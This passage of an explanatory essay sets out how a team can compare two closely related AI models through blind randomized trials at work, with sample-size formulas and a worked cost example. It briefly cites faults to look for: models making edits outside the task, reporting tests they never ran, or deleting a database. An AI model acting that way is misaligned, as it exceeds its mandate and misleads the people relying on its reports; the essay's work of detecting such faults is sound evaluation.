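A team needs only a few hundred prompts and a judge model to start searching for differences. But the search doesn't show which model is better. Some users, for example, want a model that argues with them, and others hate it. The examples so far also compare short answers, while many complaints about siblings concern long jobs. A team could instead search records of completed jobs for faults that someone can check, such as edits outside the task or reports of tests that the model never ran.

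### Blind trials in real work

To find out how much a difference matters at work, a company can assign models at random and hide their names. Staff then do their normal work and record whether they accepted each result, how much they had to redo and how long they spent supervising. Random assignment stops people from giving harder tasks to the model they think is stronger.

The closest published studies each lack part of this design. METR's 2025 trial compared using AI with not using it, and its later pilot of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 covered only one fixed task. Arena and Scale AI collect blind votes during chats on which answer people prefer, but they don't measure how much work the answer saves them.

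A team can also have both models do the same job and ask a person to pick the better result without knowing which is which. If *p* is the true share of jobs on which people prefer one model, the number of comparisons needed for 80% power is:

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
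| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

These numbers hold only if the comparisons are independent. If one person makes all 194 on a single project, the result may reflect that person's taste or something peculiar to the project.

A team that runs both models on every job doubles its computing cost and learns little about supervision. If it gives each job to only one model, it can measure supervision time but needs more jobs. To distinguish acceptance rates of 70% and 80%, it would need about 290 jobs per model, or 580 in total.

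The program can choose a model for each job or for a whole week. Weekly assignment gives people time to learn a model's habits and to meet its rarer faults, but the jobs one person does in a week tend to resemble each other and so provide less information. The required number of jobs grows by this factor:

growth factor = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of jobs a person does in a week, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same week. With 20 jobs a week and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 580 jobs become about 1,130, or 57 weeks of one person's work. Assigning models job by job is usually better unless the team mainly wants to know how users' opinions of a model change as they keep using it.

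People can sometimes recognize a model even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Siblings probably resemble each other more than these rivals do, but speed, stock phrases or a fallback notice could still identify them. The team should ask people to guess the model after each job. With two models and 100 independent guesses, chance alone would usually produce between 40 and 60 correct guesses. A higher number would mean that expectations could have influenced the results.

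People can also spoil the randomisation by choosing which jobs to include, as developers did in METR's second experiment. The program should pick the model only after someone has entered the job. If that person later switches to the other model, the time should still count against the first one. Otherwise the model that people abandon most often would look better than it is.

Trials like this are slow, and their results may not apply elsewhere. A programming team's trial is weak evidence of how the same siblings would do in a law firm. It also compares them in one harness with one set of prompts.

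### A protocol for choosing between two siblings

Suppose a team of twelve programmers uses Opus 5.5 and wonders whether to pay for Fable 5.2 on its larger jobs. All the team's figures are invented.

The team begins by working out the smallest difference that would change its choice. At the settings it would use, Fable costs $6 more per job. A programmer's time costs $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute:

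break-even saving = $6 / $1.50 = 4 minutes per job

The team writes down this saving in checking and correction time before it sees any results, then goes through the following steps:

1. Run both models on 60 finished jobs, in the same harness, with prompts tuned for each model. Include jobs that each model has failed before.
2. Compare the results without model names. Use half of the jobs to look for differences and the other half to check them.
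3. Make sure that the real cost difference is close to $6, and replace the jobs if both models pass nearly all of them.
4. Start a live trial in which a program assigns each new job at random, with equal numbers for each programmer.
5. For every job, record the minutes of supervision and rework, whether a colleague accepts the result, any serious fault, and which model the programmer thinks it was.
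6. Stop after a number of jobs fixed in advance, then compare the average times.

The first three steps are a trial run and can't show which of two closely matched models is better. With 60 jobs, the difference would be significant only if one model passed at least six that the other failed, and failed none that the other passed. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes 400 tasks and detecting a one-point improvement takes 800. Both figures assume the most favourable case, in which the better model passes every task on which the two models' results differ.

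A small private test can also be too easy. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks, for a total of $75. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 attempts, as many as Opus 5. A test like that can cheaply rule out a poor model, but with only five failures per model, there is little to compare.

The live trial needs a realistic target. Suppose the minutes spent on a job have a standard deviation of 25, and the team wants an 80% chance of a clear answer if Fable really saves 12 minutes. That is 8 minutes more than the break-even point:

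jobs per model = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 8² ≈ 153

The trial needs 306 jobs in total. If each programmer does five large jobs a week, it will take just over five weeks. If Fable really saves only 8 minutes, that saving is half as far from the break-even point, so the trial would need four times as many jobs and take about 20 weeks. By then, the company might have replaced one of the models.

The trial is also too small to compare rare faults. With 153 jobs per model, the team would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs in 1% of jobs. To distinguish a 3% fault rate from a 1% rate, the team would need about 760 jobs per model. Even one serious fault, such as a deleted database, still deserves investigation.

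Suppose the programmers spend an average of 38 minutes per job with Opus and 29 with Fable. Fable saves 9 minutes on average, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 14.6. It clearly saves time, but the interval includes values below 4 minutes, so the team hasn't shown at the usual standard that Fable is worth its price.

The team doesn't have to meet that standard, though. The standard protects researchers from announcing differences that don't exist, but the team only has to choose a model and can easily switch back. The team's best estimate is that Fable saves $7.50 per job after the extra cost, so choosing Fable is reasonable. If the saving had been one minute, with an interval from −4.6 to 6.6 minutes, the same reasoning would favour keeping Opus.
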